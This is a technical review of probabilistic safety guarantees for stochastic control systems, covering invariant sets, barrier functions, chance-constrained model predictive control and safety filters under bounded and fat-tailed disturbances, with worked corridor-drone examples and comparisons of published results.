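### A test for permanent safety

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove an exact test for bounded noise. Some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set. The theorem applies to a system with a fixed controller and makes these assumptions:

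- The next state depends continuously on the present state and the disturbance.
- The safe region and the set of disturbances are both compact.
- The disturbances are independent and share one distribution.
- That distribution has full support, meaning that it gives some probability to every neighbourhood of every disturbance in the set.

One direction is immediate, since a system that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it. For the other, let $V(x)$ be the probability of staying safe forever from $x$, with $V = 0$ outside the safe region. This probability equals its own average over the next state:

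$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(x')\right]$$

Because $V$ is continuous and the region is compact, $V$ reaches a maximum $m$ somewhere in the region. At a state where $V = m$, the average of $V over the next state is also $m$. Since $V$ never exceeds $m$, the next state also has $V = m$ with probability one. Once the system is in the set $S$ of states where $V = m$, it therefore stays there forever with probability one, so $m = 1$.

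For the last step, suppose some allowed disturbance could move the system from $S$ to a point outside it. Because $S$ is closed and the system is continuous, all sufficiently similar disturbances would do the same. Because the noise has full support, these disturbances together have positive probability, which contradicts the previous step. So $S$ is safe against every allowed disturbance, not only typical ones.

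Under these assumptions, the highest probability of permanent safety over all starting states is either 0 or 1. For example, if gusts can reach 1.1 and corrections cannot exceed 1, the corridor contains no robust invariant set. If the gusts are also independent and spread over the whole range from −1.1 to 1.1, a drone with any fixed, continuous control rule will eventually leave the corridor. The argument depends on knowing the true range, because a designer who assumes a limit of 1.1 when no gust exceeds 1 would find no invariant set even though permanent safety is possible.

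The theorem requires a compact set of disturbances, so it does not cover unbounded noise. For unbounded gusts in the corridor, the bound $(1-p)^T$ gives the corresponding result directly.

### Certifying states outside the invariant set

Wu and colleagues use the theorem to certify systems in two stages. They first compute a robust invariant set $S$, for which they need to know the equations of motion and the range of the disturbance but not its distribution. They then show that a system starting outside $S$ will probably reach it without first leaving the safe region, and will stay safe from then on.

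The second stage looks for a function $g$ that is zero or negative outside the safe region and at most $H$ in the part of it outside $S$. Until the system reaches $S$, each step must multiply $g$ by at least $\gamma$, a number above 1. If $g$ starts at $\beta$ or more, it can grow in this way for only so long before it would exceed $H$. The system must therefore enter $S$ within

$$K = \left\lfloor \log_\gamma \frac{H}{\beta} \right\rfloor + 1$$

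steps, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With $\gamma = 1.1$ and $H = 4\beta$, for example, $K$ is 15.

Requiring this growth for every possible disturbance would often certify nothing new, so the method requires it only for a sample of disturbances. If $g$ has $m$ adjustable coefficients, $\frac{2}{\varepsilon}(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m)$ samples are enough to conclude, with confidence $1-\delta$, that each step succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The system then reaches $S$ and stays safe forever with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^K$. $K$ includes only the steps needed to reach $S$, so the guarantee does not weaken over time.

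One test used a two-dimensional system inside a disc. The disturbance could range from −1 to 1, but its standard deviation was only 0.07. The largest robust invariant set covered 10% of the disc, because it had to withstand disturbances 14 standard deviations from the mean. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and 99.9% confidence, the method certified, on average, a positive probability of permanent safety for 86% of the disc and a probability of at least 0.8 for 43%. From one starting point outside the invariant set, the certified probability was 0.94. An earlier method by some of the same researchers covers only a fixed number of steps. Its bound for $K$ steps is $0.97^K$, which is below 5% at 100 steps.

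These certified probabilities are very conservative. Even from the edge of the disc, the probability of leaving at the next step is only about one in ten million. The method isn't given the distribution, so it can't account for how rare the large disturbances are.

Another test drew disturbances from a Student-t distribution cut off at ±0.5. The invariant set depends on the cut-off but not on the shape of the tail inside that range. If the real disturbances had no such limit, the system would no longer be guaranteed to stay in $S$, so the guarantee for every starting state would also fail.

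### Noise that fades

A system with unbounded noise can stay safe forever if the noise weakens quickly enough. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) shows this by adding up the probabilities of first leaving the safe region at each step. A system can leave for the first time only once, so this sum is the probability of ever leaving. It can be small even if every term is positive.

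To bound the sum, they assume that the controller makes the mean-square distance from the origin shrink at a steady rate:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|x_t\|^2\right] \le c\rho^t \|x_0\|^2, \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1$$

If every unsafe state has $\|x\|^2 \ge a$, Markov's inequality says that $x_t$ is unsafe with probability at most $c\rho^t\|x_0\|^2/a$. Adding these up over all steps gives

$$P(\text{ever unsafe}) \le \frac{c\,\|x_0\|^2}{a(1-\rho)}$$

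Suppose the drone's position follows $x_{t+1} = \tfrac12 x_t w_t$, where $w_t$ has mean zero and variance one. The mean square of the position falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step, so $\rho = 0.25$ and $c = 1$, and in the corridor $a = 25$. The probability that a drone starting 1 unit from the centre ever leaves the corridor is at most 5.3%. The calculation uses only the variance of the noise, so it also applies to the Student-t distribution that caused failure within seconds in the earlier example.

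This agrees with the invariance theorem. The noise in this system multiplies the position, so it has no effect at the centre, and a drone there stays there whatever the value of $w_t$. The centre is therefore a robust invariant set, even though the noise is unbounded.

Noise that is added to the position can also fade over time. Suppose the controller steers to the centre line at every step, and the standard deviation of the gusts starts at 1 and halves after each step. The walls are then 5 standard deviations away at the first step, 10 at the second and 20 at the third. With Student-t gusts, the probability of ever leaving is about 0.4%, compared with 96% in 1,000 steps if the standard deviation stays at 1. The invariance theorem doesn't apply because the gusts' distribution changes from step to step.

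Fat-tailed noise must shrink faster than Gaussian noise for the drone to have a chance of staying in the safe region forever. If the standard deviation falls as $k^{-s}$ after $k$ steps, the probabilities of leaving at each step have a finite sum under Gaussian noise for any positive $s$. Under the t distribution, the sum is finite only if $s$ exceeds 1/3, and otherwise the drone eventually leaves with probability one. For noise with tail index $\alpha$, the threshold is $1/\alpha$.

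Cordiano and colleagues also adapt the sum for learning. They add a state variable that equals 1 at the first violation and 0 otherwise. The variable's expected total over time is the probability of ever failing, so a learning program can treat permanent safety as an ordinary limit on that total. This makes the problem easier to solve, but the designer still has to know that some controller can meet the limit. Steering a drone to the centre line does not weaken the wind, so the fading that makes permanent safety possible must come from the system itself.

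### Continuous time

In some models, the controller can respond at every instant. These models usually describe the noise as Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over any period is Gaussian. The controller may then have time to respond as the state approaches the boundary.

In 2021 Andrew Clark published a theorem that seemed to guarantee permanent safety under unbounded noise. It used a barrier function, a function of the state whose expected or worst-case change bounds the risk of leaving the safe region. Clark's barrier function, $h$, is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The theorem required the controller to keep the average rate of change of $h$ at or above $-h$. Without noise, this condition keeps the system safe because $h$ decays no faster than exponentially and so never reaches zero.

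*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) later showed that this condition is not enough when there is noise. Its counterexample is plain Brownian motion with no controller and $h(x) = x$. The average rate of change of $h$ is zero, which is above $-h$ whenever $x$ is positive, so the condition holds. But Brownian motion that starts at 1 reaches zero within one unit of time with probability 32%, and within 100 units with probability 92%.

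The original proof divided time into intervals at the moments when $h$ crosses a chosen level, and argued from each interval to the next. This assumes the intervals eventually cover all of time. But when Brownian motion reaches a level, it immediately crosses that level infinitely often, so the crossing moments all coincide and the argument never gets past the first. Five later papers listed by So and colleagues relied on the theorem.

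They also work out what would be enough. Write the motion of $h$ as

$$dh = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

where $\mu$ is the drift, or average rate of change, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $W$ is Brownian motion. Suppose that near the boundary $\mu/\sigma^2 = \gamma h^{-p}$ for some constants $\gamma$ and $p$. Then $h$ never reaches zero if $p > 1$, or if $p = 1$ and $\gamma \ge 1/2$. If $p < 1$ and the noise does not die away, it reaches zero with positive probability.

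The threshold of 1/2 comes from a short calculation. When $p = 1$ and $\gamma$ is below 1/2, the average of $h^{1-2\gamma}$ stays constant over time. If $h$ starts at $x$, the probability that it reaches zero before it reaches some higher level $b$ is therefore

$$1 - \left(\frac{x}{b}\right)^{1-2\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1/4$ and a start halfway to $b$, the probability is 29%. As $\gamma$ rises to 1/2, the exponent and the probability both fall to zero.

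The controller must therefore push harder as the system nears the boundary, unless the noise weakens there. Even a push that grows without limit can be too weak. For example, with constant noise and a drift of $h^{-1/2}$, which becomes infinite at the boundary, $h$ still reaches the boundary with positive probability. No motor can deliver an infinite force, so a real controller facing constant noise does not meet the condition.

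The guarantee also depends on continuous paths. The positive result by So and colleagues, for functions that become infinite at the boundary, relies on the fact that a continuous path must touch the boundary before crossing it. A process that jumps can go from well inside the region to well outside without coming near the boundary, where the controller would push hard.

This matters for fat tails because a process must jump if its changes over separate periods are independent, fat-tailed and follow the same distribution over periods of equal length. The only continuous process with independent changes that follow the same distribution in this way is Brownian motion with constant drift, whose changes are Gaussian. A digital controller has a similar problem even under Gaussian noise, since it holds each action for a short time and the state may cross the boundary before the controller chooses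 the next one.

### A bound for a finite run

If permanent safety is impossible, a designer can still limit the risk over a fixed number of steps. Harold Kushner developed the standard method in the 1960s. It uses a barrier function $B$ that is never negative, is at least $\lambda$ at every unsafe state, and rises by at most $c$ per step on average while the system is safe:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[B(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k\right] \le B(x_k) + c$$

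Follow the system until it first leaves the safe region or until $T$ steps have passed, whichever comes first. The average value of $B$ at that moment is at most $B(x_0) + cT$. If the system has left with probability $q$, the average is at least $\lambda q$, because $B$ is at least $\lambda$ in those cases and at least zero in all others. Therefore

$$P(\text{leaves within } T \text{ steps}) \le \frac{B(x_0) + cT}{\lambda}$$

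In the corridor, we use $B(x) = x^2$ and start on the centre line. The controller steers to the centre at each step, so the next position equals the gust, which has a mean square of 1. This gives $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 25$, so the bound is $T/25$. It holds for both distributions because they have the same variance.

A higher power separates safe from unsafe states more sharply. With $B(x) = x^4$, $\lambda$ rises to 625 while the Gaussian fourth moment is 3, so the bound falls to $3T/625$. For the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the fourth moment is infinite, so no finite $c$ exists and the method gives no bound.

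| Barrier function | Bound with Gaussian gusts | Bound with Student-t gusts |
|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | $0.04\,T$ | $0.04\,T$ |
| $x^4$ | $0.0048\,T$ | none |
| $x^{26}$ | $0.0000053\,T$ | none |
| $x^4$, but never more than 625 | $0.0048\,T$ | $0.0094\,T$ |
| Actual risk at each step | 0.00000057 | 0.0032 |

With Gaussian noise, the best power comes within a factor of 10 of the actual risk. With the t distribution, only powers below 3 have a finite average, and the best of them gives about $0.036\,T$, which is 11 times the actual risk.

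Barrier functions can still work when the noise has fat tails, as the fourth row shows. The method requires $B$ to be at least $\lambda$ outside the corridor, but $B$ need not keep growing there. It can therefore have an upper limit, which guarantees a finite average. To calculate that average, the designer may need to know more about the distribution than a list of its moments.

Capping $B$ also loses information about how far out the drone lands. With the uncapped $B(x) = x^2$, the same argument shows that, for any $r$ above 5, the drone leaves and lands more than $r$ from the centre with probability at most $T/r^2$. If $B$ is capped at the wall, the bound doesn't fall as $r$ grows.

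Bounds of this kind show that a system certain to fail eventually may still be very unlikely to fail in practice. Suppose the gusts are uniformly distributed between −1.1 and 1.1, and the controller can push the drone towards the centre by up to 1. The drone will eventually leave the corridor with probability one. But with $B(x) = e^{46|x|}$, we can take $c = e^{47}$ and $\lambda = e^{230}$, so the risk over $T$ steps is below $T \times 10^{-79}$. At 100 steps a second, the risk over a billion years is less than $10^{-60}$, provided that the gusts are independent and never exceed 1.1 in size.

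### Searching for a barrier function

Designers usually search for $B$ by computer. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, search among polynomials. The average of a polynomial depends only on the moments of the noise, which have simple formulas when the noise is Gaussian.

They also allow the expected value of $B$ to depend on its present value. If $B$ is scaled to be at least 1 at every unsafe state, their condition is

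$$\mathbb{E}\left[B(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k\right] \le \frac{B(x_k)}{\tilde\alpha} + \tilde\beta$$

With $\tilde\alpha = 1$ this is the earlier condition. If $\tilde\alpha$ is above 1 and $\tilde\beta$ is small enough, the risk over $N$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1 - B(x_0))(1-\tilde\beta)^N$$

In the corridor with $B(x) = x^2/25$, this gives $1 - 0.96^N$. After 25 steps the bound is 64%, whereas the simpler formula gives 100%. The actual risk by then is about 8% with the t distribution and about 0.001% with Gaussian gusts.

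In *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025) obtain tighter bounds by first passing the safety margin through a curved function. They tested three versions on a simulated inverted pendulum with Gaussian noise. The margin $h$ was quadratic in the pendulum's angle and speed, and each bound covered 100 steps starting from the upright position.

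| Function used | Bound on the risk of leaving | What the noise must have |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in $h$ | 21.1% | a finite second moment |
| Square of $1-h$ | 0.16% | a finite fourth moment |
| Exponential, $e^{-10h}$ | 0.10% | tails about as light as a Gaussian's |

The tighter bounds require lighter tails. The exponential version needs the exponential of the squared disturbance to have a finite average, but this average is infinite for any heavy-tailed noise and even for Gaussian noise whose variance is too large. This requirement is easy to overlook because the proofs for all three bounds assume Gaussian noise.

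The exponential version also works for unbounded safe regions, such as all the space around a set of obstacles. With four circular obstacles, the bound on the risk of leaving the safe region within 300 steps was 0.30%, and none of 200 simulated runs left it. The runs alone would show only that the risk is below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence, so the 0.30% bound depends on the proof and its assumption of Gaussian noise.

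Some results, such as $(1-p)^T$, instead give an upper bound on the probability that a system stays safe. In *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) observe that an earlier barrier method for finding such bounds required the barrier function to have a maximum over all states reachable in one step. If gusts are unbounded, these states extend without limit, so the only polynomials that meet the requirement are constants, which give an uninformative bound of 1 or more. Their new conditions remove the requirement, so a computer can search among polynomials again.

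### Limiting the risk at each step

Mestres and colleagues control the probability of a bad step directly. They let $\Delta h$ be the margin $h$ at the next step minus a chosen fraction of the present margin, and require $\Delta h \ge 0$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ from every safe state. The system then stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$. If the designer knows only the mean and variance of $\Delta h$, it is enough that

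$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta h] \ge \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta h)\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}$$

This is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality again, and the margin it requires grows with the length of the run. For 99% confidence in 1,000 safe steps, the average of $\Delta h$ must be about 315 standard deviations above zero, compared with about 4.3 if $\Delta h$ were known to be Gaussian.

This condition uses the variance of the margin, which may depend on higher moments of the noise. For a robot in a corridor, Mestres and colleagues use $h = 0.5^2 - y^2$, where $y$ is the sideways position. The variance of $y^2$ depends on the fourth moment of the disturbance, which is infinite under the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The condition therefore cannot hold under that distribution, even though the disturbance has a finite variance. Using the straight-line distance to one wall as the margin would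 avoid this, but each wall would need a separate condition.

They also offer a version that needs the mean and an upper limit on $\Delta h$, and two that use samples. All can work as filters, which replace a learner's chosen action with the nearest one that meets the condition. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 20 steps, the theory guarantees only a 12% probability of a safe run, but in simulations with Gaussian noise, far fewer runs failed than this allows.

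They then tested one of the sample-based filters on a four-legged robot crossing a sideways-sloping ramp covered in slippery plates, after recording 5,000 steps of disturbances on the course. The robot consistently left the safe region without a filter or with one that assumed no disturbance. With the new filter, it stayed inside in four out of five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. The proof behind this filter also assumes that the terms the filter estimates from samples are bounded.

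## Predictive controllers that replan under unbounded disturbances

The filters described so far need a safe set or a barrier function that a designer computes in advance. Model predictive control instead checks predicted states for safety while the system runs. At each step, the controller uses a model of the system to find a sequence of actions that keeps the predicted states safe at the lowest predicted cost. It applies the first action, measures the new state and plans again. The plan must usually also end in a terminal set, a region where a simple, known rule would keep the system safe from then on.

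Such a planner can also filter a learned policy by replacing each proposed action with the nearest one that begins a valid plan. Suppose a drone is 5 units from a wall, flies towards it at 3 units per step, and can change its speed by at most 1 per step. Under full braking, it travels 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 units over three steps and stops after 4.5 units. If the learned policy proposes holding the speed at 3, the drone would be 2 units from the wall after one step, too close to stop in time. The filter instead reduces the speed by 0.83, the smallest reduction that still lets the drone stop before the wall. If the drone were far enough from the wall, the filter would leave the same proposal unchanged.

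### How a single gust leaves no valid plan

Both uses require a valid plan at every step. A controller is recursively feasible if finding a valid plan now guarantees that it can find one at every later step. Without disturbances, the controller can always form the next plan by dropping the action it has just carried out from the old plan and adding one from the terminal rule at the end. This new plan is valid because the system has arrived exactly where the old plan predicted. The same argument works for bounded disturbances if the designer keeps the predicted path far enough from the constraint boundaries to allow for the worst case.

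An unbounded disturbance can push the system into a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. In the corridor, where the safe region is $|x| \le 5$ and corrections cannot exceed 1, suppose a gust of 8 blows a drone from the centre line to $x = 8$. At best, the drone can move to 7, then 6, then 5. A planner that requires every predicted position to be inside the corridor therefore has no valid plan and returns no action, although pushing inwards at full strength is obviously right.

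Any position beyond 6 has this effect. A gust of unit variance carries a drone that far from the centre line with probability 0.19% under the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and about two in a billion under the Gaussian. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems with Unbounded Additive Uncertainties*, Li, Li and He (2021) say that feasibility typically cannot be guaranteed in this setting. They prove that a valid plan exists at later steps with a certain probability, then soften the condition on the starting state to cover the remaining cases.

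The existing results for unbounded noise relax either the safety constraints or the requirement that the plan start from the measured state, according to Knaup and Tsiotras (2024) in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*.

### Planning from a nominal state

Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, relax the starting state. They split the true state into a nominal state $z$, which follows the plan as if there were no disturbances, and an error $e = x - z$. For a linear system $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$, the controller applies

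$$u_k = v_k + Ke_k$$

where $v_k$ is the planned action and the fixed matrix $K$ pulls the true state back towards the nominal one. The error then follows

$$e_{k+1} = (A+BK)e_k + w_k$$

and does not depend on the plan. A designer can therefore calculate in advance a region that contains the error at each step with, say, 90% probability, and keep the nominal state at least that far inside the safe region.

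At each step, the planner starts from the nominal state it predicted one step earlier, regardless of the disturbance. The planner's constraints apply only to the nominal state, so the previous plan, shifted forward one step, is always valid. The measured state enters through the objective function, which favours actions that suit the true state. Hewing and colleagues call this indirect feedback. They prove that if a valid plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, and that the true state satisfies the constraint at each step with the required probability.

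Suppose the controller in the corridor corrects half the error at each step and, for now, can push with unlimited force. With independent gusts of unit variance, the standard deviation of the error approaches 1.15. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error stays within 3.65 with probability at least 90%, so the nominal position must stay within 1.35 of the centre. If a gust of 8 strikes while the nominal position is 0, the nominal position remains 0 and a valid plan still exists. The controller then corrects with a push of 4 towards the centre.

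The proof allows disturbances that depend on one another, provided the designer knows how their means and variances change over time. Hewing and colleagues demonstrate this on a four-room building, where a cold hour makes the next hour likely to be cold too.

But the proof requires that push of 4. Hewing and colleagues put a chance constraint on the input as well as on the state, and note that hard input limits can generally be met only when disturbances are bounded. With Gaussian gusts, the rule of correcting half the error requires a push of more than 1 on about 8% of steps. If the motor cannot deliver that push, the error equation no longer holds and the calculated 90% region no longer applies.

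### A simulated comparison

Hewing and colleagues compared three controllers on a mass that moves along a line under random Gaussian accelerations of unit variance. The mass started at rest, 10 units from its target. Its speed had to stay at or below 3 with probability at least 80% at each step, and there was no limit on the force. All three controllers planned 30 steps ahead, used the same $K$ and kept the nominal speed at or below 1.47. They differed in how they used the measured state:

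- Without feedback into the plan, the cost depended on the nominal state alone.
- With indirect feedback, the measured state entered through the cost.
- With direct feedback, an earlier method, the nominal state was reset to the measured state whenever a valid plan existed from there.

Each controller ran 1,000 times for 100 steps. The researchers then repeated the test with the motor at a fifth of the strength the controllers assumed, and added a version of indirect feedback that penalises predicted states outside the tightened limits.

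| Motor | Feedback into the plan | Average cost | Average cost from step 20 | Highest violation rate at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | none | 10.41 | 7.2 | 10.3% |
| As modelled | indirect | 7.76 | 4.33 | 8.0% |
| As modelled | direct | 7.71 | 4.28 | 6.9% |
| One-fifth strength | none | 130.10 | 135.79 | 21.7% |
| One-fifth strength | indirect | 91.22 | 93.24 | 19.8% |
| One-fifth strength | direct | 145.68 | 156.03 | 11.0% |
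| One-fifth strength | indirect, with penalty | 116.87 | 120.42 | 11.3% |

With the correct model, indirect feedback performed almost as well as direct feedback, whose proof needs stronger assumptions about the noise. All three controllers kept the risk of breaking the limit well below the permitted 20%. The margin allows for errors in both directions, but when a mass is already moving fast towards its target, only an error that adds to its speed can break the limit. This halves the risk to about 10%.

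With the weak motor, indirect feedback had the lowest cost, but its violation rate of 19.8% is too close to the 20% limit to show that it met the requirement. Adding the penalty nearly halved that rate and raised the cost by 28%. These runs test a wrong model of the motor but not a wrong model of the tail, because the noise was Gaussian throughout, as the margins assumed.

### The flat-tyre objection

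The probability in this guarantee is the one a designer would calculate at time zero, before any gust has struck. If the corridor's gusts follow the Student-t distribution, a gust exceeds 20 about once in 19,000 steps, or every three minutes at 100 steps a second. If such a gust throws the drone from the centre line to 20, correcting half the error brings it to 10, and the next gust has only about a 0.16% chance of putting it back inside the corridor. The 90% guarantee still holds because it averages over all possible runs, most of which have no such gust at that moment.

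Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, compare this to a driver who already has a puncture, so the odds of getting one, as they stood at the start of the journey, are no longer useful. They also find the approach inconsistent because it does not allow the system to start from a state with no valid plan, yet if the system reaches that same state later, it plans from a fictitious state instead.

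Hewing and colleagues had argued for time-zero probabilities seven years earlier. A controller can keep the state safe with high probability over all runs even if the forecast risk from some particular state exceeds the allowed level. Requiring every forecast to stay within that level can make the controller needlessly cautious, and under unbounded disturbances it often leaves the controller with no valid plan. They also suggested using the penalty from their simulations to make the plan respond when the true state nears a limit.

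Fiacchini and colleagues always plan from the measured state and enlarge the constraints when necessary. A factor $\gamma \ge 1$ multiplies the size of the safe region, and the planning objective penalises every increase. If the drone is at 8 and can correct its position by at most 1, its best next position is 7 on average. Allowing a 1% chance of violation under a unit Gaussian gust adds a margin of 2.33, so the corridor must grow by a factor of at least 1.87. From its present state, the drone will then be within 9.33 of the centre with 99% probability, but this doesn't guarantee that it will be inside the original corridor. They prove that the need for enlargement vanishes over time in expectation, though a later gust can bring it back.

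Neither method can make a drone at position 8 safe at the next step. The time-zero guarantee is useful to someone responsible for the failure rate of a thousand drones, but an operator deciding whether to shut one down needs a forecast from that drone's measured position. Knaup and Tsiotras also object that indirect feedback ignores the latest measurement when it applies the constraints. Much the same objection applies to their own method, which is for systems that change over time, because they prove feasibility by starting each plan from the distribution predicted at the previous step.

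The objection matters more for a safety filter. Neither feasibility nor the chance constraint depends on the cost, so a designer could replace the cost with the distance from the learned policy's proposed action, and both proofs would still hold, however bad the policy. But the measured state influenced the plan only through the cost, so after this change a poor policy can delay recovery even though the filter meets its guarantee. Suppose the drone is at 8, its nominal position is 0, and the learned policy proposes no push. The filter may move the nominal position out to 1.35, so it applies a push of 2.65 instead of 4. That leaves the drone at 5.35, still outside the corridor, whereas the plain correction would have brought it to 4.

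### Discounting future violations

Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, plan from the measured state but change the constraint. They limit a sum of violation probabilities in which later steps count for less:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, P(\text{unsafe at step } k) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the allowance. After each gust, the controller adjusts the old plan to account for it, calculates the allowance the adjusted plan needs, and uses that as the new limit, which guarantees that the adjusted plan is valid.

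The allowance can grow sharply after a large gust. For a drone at 8, the method's bound on the risk at the present step is $8^2/5^2 = 2.56$, which is above 1, the maximum for a probability. The original limit still holds because such increases are rare enough. Yan and colleagues prove that the discounted allowance falls on average by at least the bound on the present step's risk. Adding this up over all steps shows that the discounted sum of the risks, evaluated at time zero, never exceeds the first allowance. The proof uses only the mean and variance of the gusts.

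How strict the constraint is depends on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$. Yan and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 3.5$ in their numerical example. With these values, a system that is safe for the first 10 steps and unsafe at every step after that satisfies the constraint, because its discounted sum is $0.9^{10}/0.1 = 3.49$. The controller's sum was much lower, about 0.83 over 1,000 simulated runs with Gaussian noise, and they attribute the gap to the looseness of Chebyshev's inequality.

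### Switching to a backup

A third repair is to switch to a backup controller whenever the planner has no valid plan. Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2024) do this in *Probabilistically Input-to-State Stable Stochastic Model Predictive Control*. They study systems that settle down when left alone, so the backup can apply no control. They prove that if the region where planning works meets a size condition, the state returns to that region in finite time with probability one.

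Their guarantee for the combined controller limits how far the state strays. For any horizon $M$ and any tolerated failure probability $\varepsilon$, there are functions $\beta$ and $\rho$ such that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

$$\|x_{k+i}\| \le \beta(\|x_k\|, i) + \rho(\text{size of the noise}) \quad \text{for all } i \le M$$

The first term decays as $i$ grows. The second increases with the root mean square of the noise. The bound starts from the present state, so it still applies after a large gust, but it does not guarantee that the state is inside the safe region.

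Finite higher moments imply finite variance, but Pfefferkorn and Findeisen remark that the converse holds, which is false. The Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, for example, has finite variance but an infinite fourth moment. The error does not affect their stability proofs, which use only the variance. In 100 simulated runs with Gaussian noise and a tolerated violation probability of 15%, a small fraction left the safe set, and all of those returned.

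The corridor drone does not meet their conditions, because nothing pulls it back when the controller stops. It would need a backup that pushes it inwards at full strength, which takes about three steps from 8.

### Violations in proportion to the disturbance

The guarantee of Pfefferkorn and Findeisen is a probabilistic version of input-to-state stability, which makes no use of probability. A system has this property if, for every sequence of disturbances,

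$$\|x_k\| \le \beta(\|x_0\|, k) + \gamma\!\left(\max_{j<k}\|w_j\|\right)$$

where $\beta$ fades over time and $\gamma$ is now a function that starts at zero and increases. Small disturbances cause small deviations, large ones cause large deviations, and no threshold exists beyond which the guarantee stops.

Suppose a spring pulls the drone a fifth of the way back to the centre at each step, so $x_{k+1} = 0.8x_k + w_k$ without any control. Then $|x_k|$ is at most $0.8^k|x_0|$ plus five times the largest gust so far. If a single gust of 8 hits the drone at the centre, its next positions are 8, 6.4, 5.12 and 4.10, and it is back in the corridor three steps after reaching 8.

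The tail still determines how useful this bound is over a long run, because the largest gust grows with the number of steps. Over a million steps (just under three hours at 100 steps a second), the largest unit-variance gust is typically about 5 if the gusts are Gaussian and about 75 if they follow the Student-t distribution.

*A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) describes a planner that can start each plan from a state $\bar x$ other than the measured one, chosen so that a valid plan exists. The planner's objective includes a penalty that grows with the distance between $\bar x$ and the measured state. At each step, the planner applies the first action of the plan for $\bar x$ to the real system. This works because the systems studied are stable without control, so two copies that start in different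 states and receive the same actions move closer together. Unlike indirect feedback, the method chooses $\bar x$ anew from each measurement.

They also bound the total damage. If $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the safe region, $d_0$ the distance from the first state to the region where the ordinary planner works, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty, then

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} d(x_k)^2 \le c_1 d_0^2 + \frac{c_2}{\lambda} + c_3\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\|w_k\|^2$$

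for constants that depend on the system. This limits how bad the violations are as well as how often they occur. It also holds for every sequence of disturbances, so it remains true when the noise has infinite variance. The right-hand side then grows faster than the length of the run. For a tail index of 1.5, the sum of squares over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{4/3}$, so the bound per step is about 100 times larger after a million steps than at the start. Köhler and Zeilinger call the bound largely qualitative, since the constants are hard to pin down tightly.

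Ordinary softening, which penalises predicted violations but keeps the terminal set, is less reliable. Köhler and Zeilinger simulated four connected water tanks under random disturbances that grew and then faded. The ordinary planner soon had no valid plan, and the one with softened constraints also failed because it could not reach its terminal set. Their own planner kept running throughout. With no disturbance, all three behaved almost identically, so the added protection had little effect on normal operation. The test disturbances were uniformly distributed and never exceeded 0.05, so the simulation did not test unbounded disturbances, and the claim that the planner handles them rests on the proof.

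### The price of distrusting the bell curve

Planners that use chance constraints need a margin between the predicted path and the wall. If a designer knows only the variance $\sigma^2$ of the error $Y$, and that its mean is zero, the margin again comes from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also known as Cantelli's inequality. For any $a$ and $b$ above zero, $Y \ge a$ implies $(Y+b)^2 \ge (a+b)^2$. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most $(\sigma^2+b^2)/(a+b)^2$. The best choice, $b = \sigma^2/a$, gives

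$$P(Y \ge a) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + a^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to the tolerated probability $\delta$ gives a margin of $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$. Pfefferkorn and Findeisen use this formula when they know only the variance, and the exact quantile when they know the distribution.

| Tolerated probability, one wall | Gaussian | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Only the variance known |
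|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 1.36 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.62 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.90 | 31.6 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 60 | 1,000 |

The margins are in standard deviations. At an allowed risk of 1%, wrongly assuming a Gaussian when the error follows the Student-t distribution does little harm, since the true risk is 1.4%. Most of the increase in the margin from 2.33 to 9.95 protects against stranger distributions. In the worst one, the error equals 9.95 standard deviations with probability 1% and is otherwise slightly negative. At an allowed risk of one in a million, the same mistake is dangerous, because the Student-t margin is more than 12 times the Gaussian margin.

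A margin of this kind can rule out every plan. In the simulation by Hewing and colleagues, the standard deviation of the speed error was about 1.2. If only the variance were known, an 80% requirement would limit the nominal speed to 0.33, compared with 1.47 under the Gaussian assumption. The plan had to cover 10 units in 30 steps, which is impossible at a speed of 0.33, so the controller would have had no valid plan even at the start. With a 90% requirement, the margin would exceed the speed limit.

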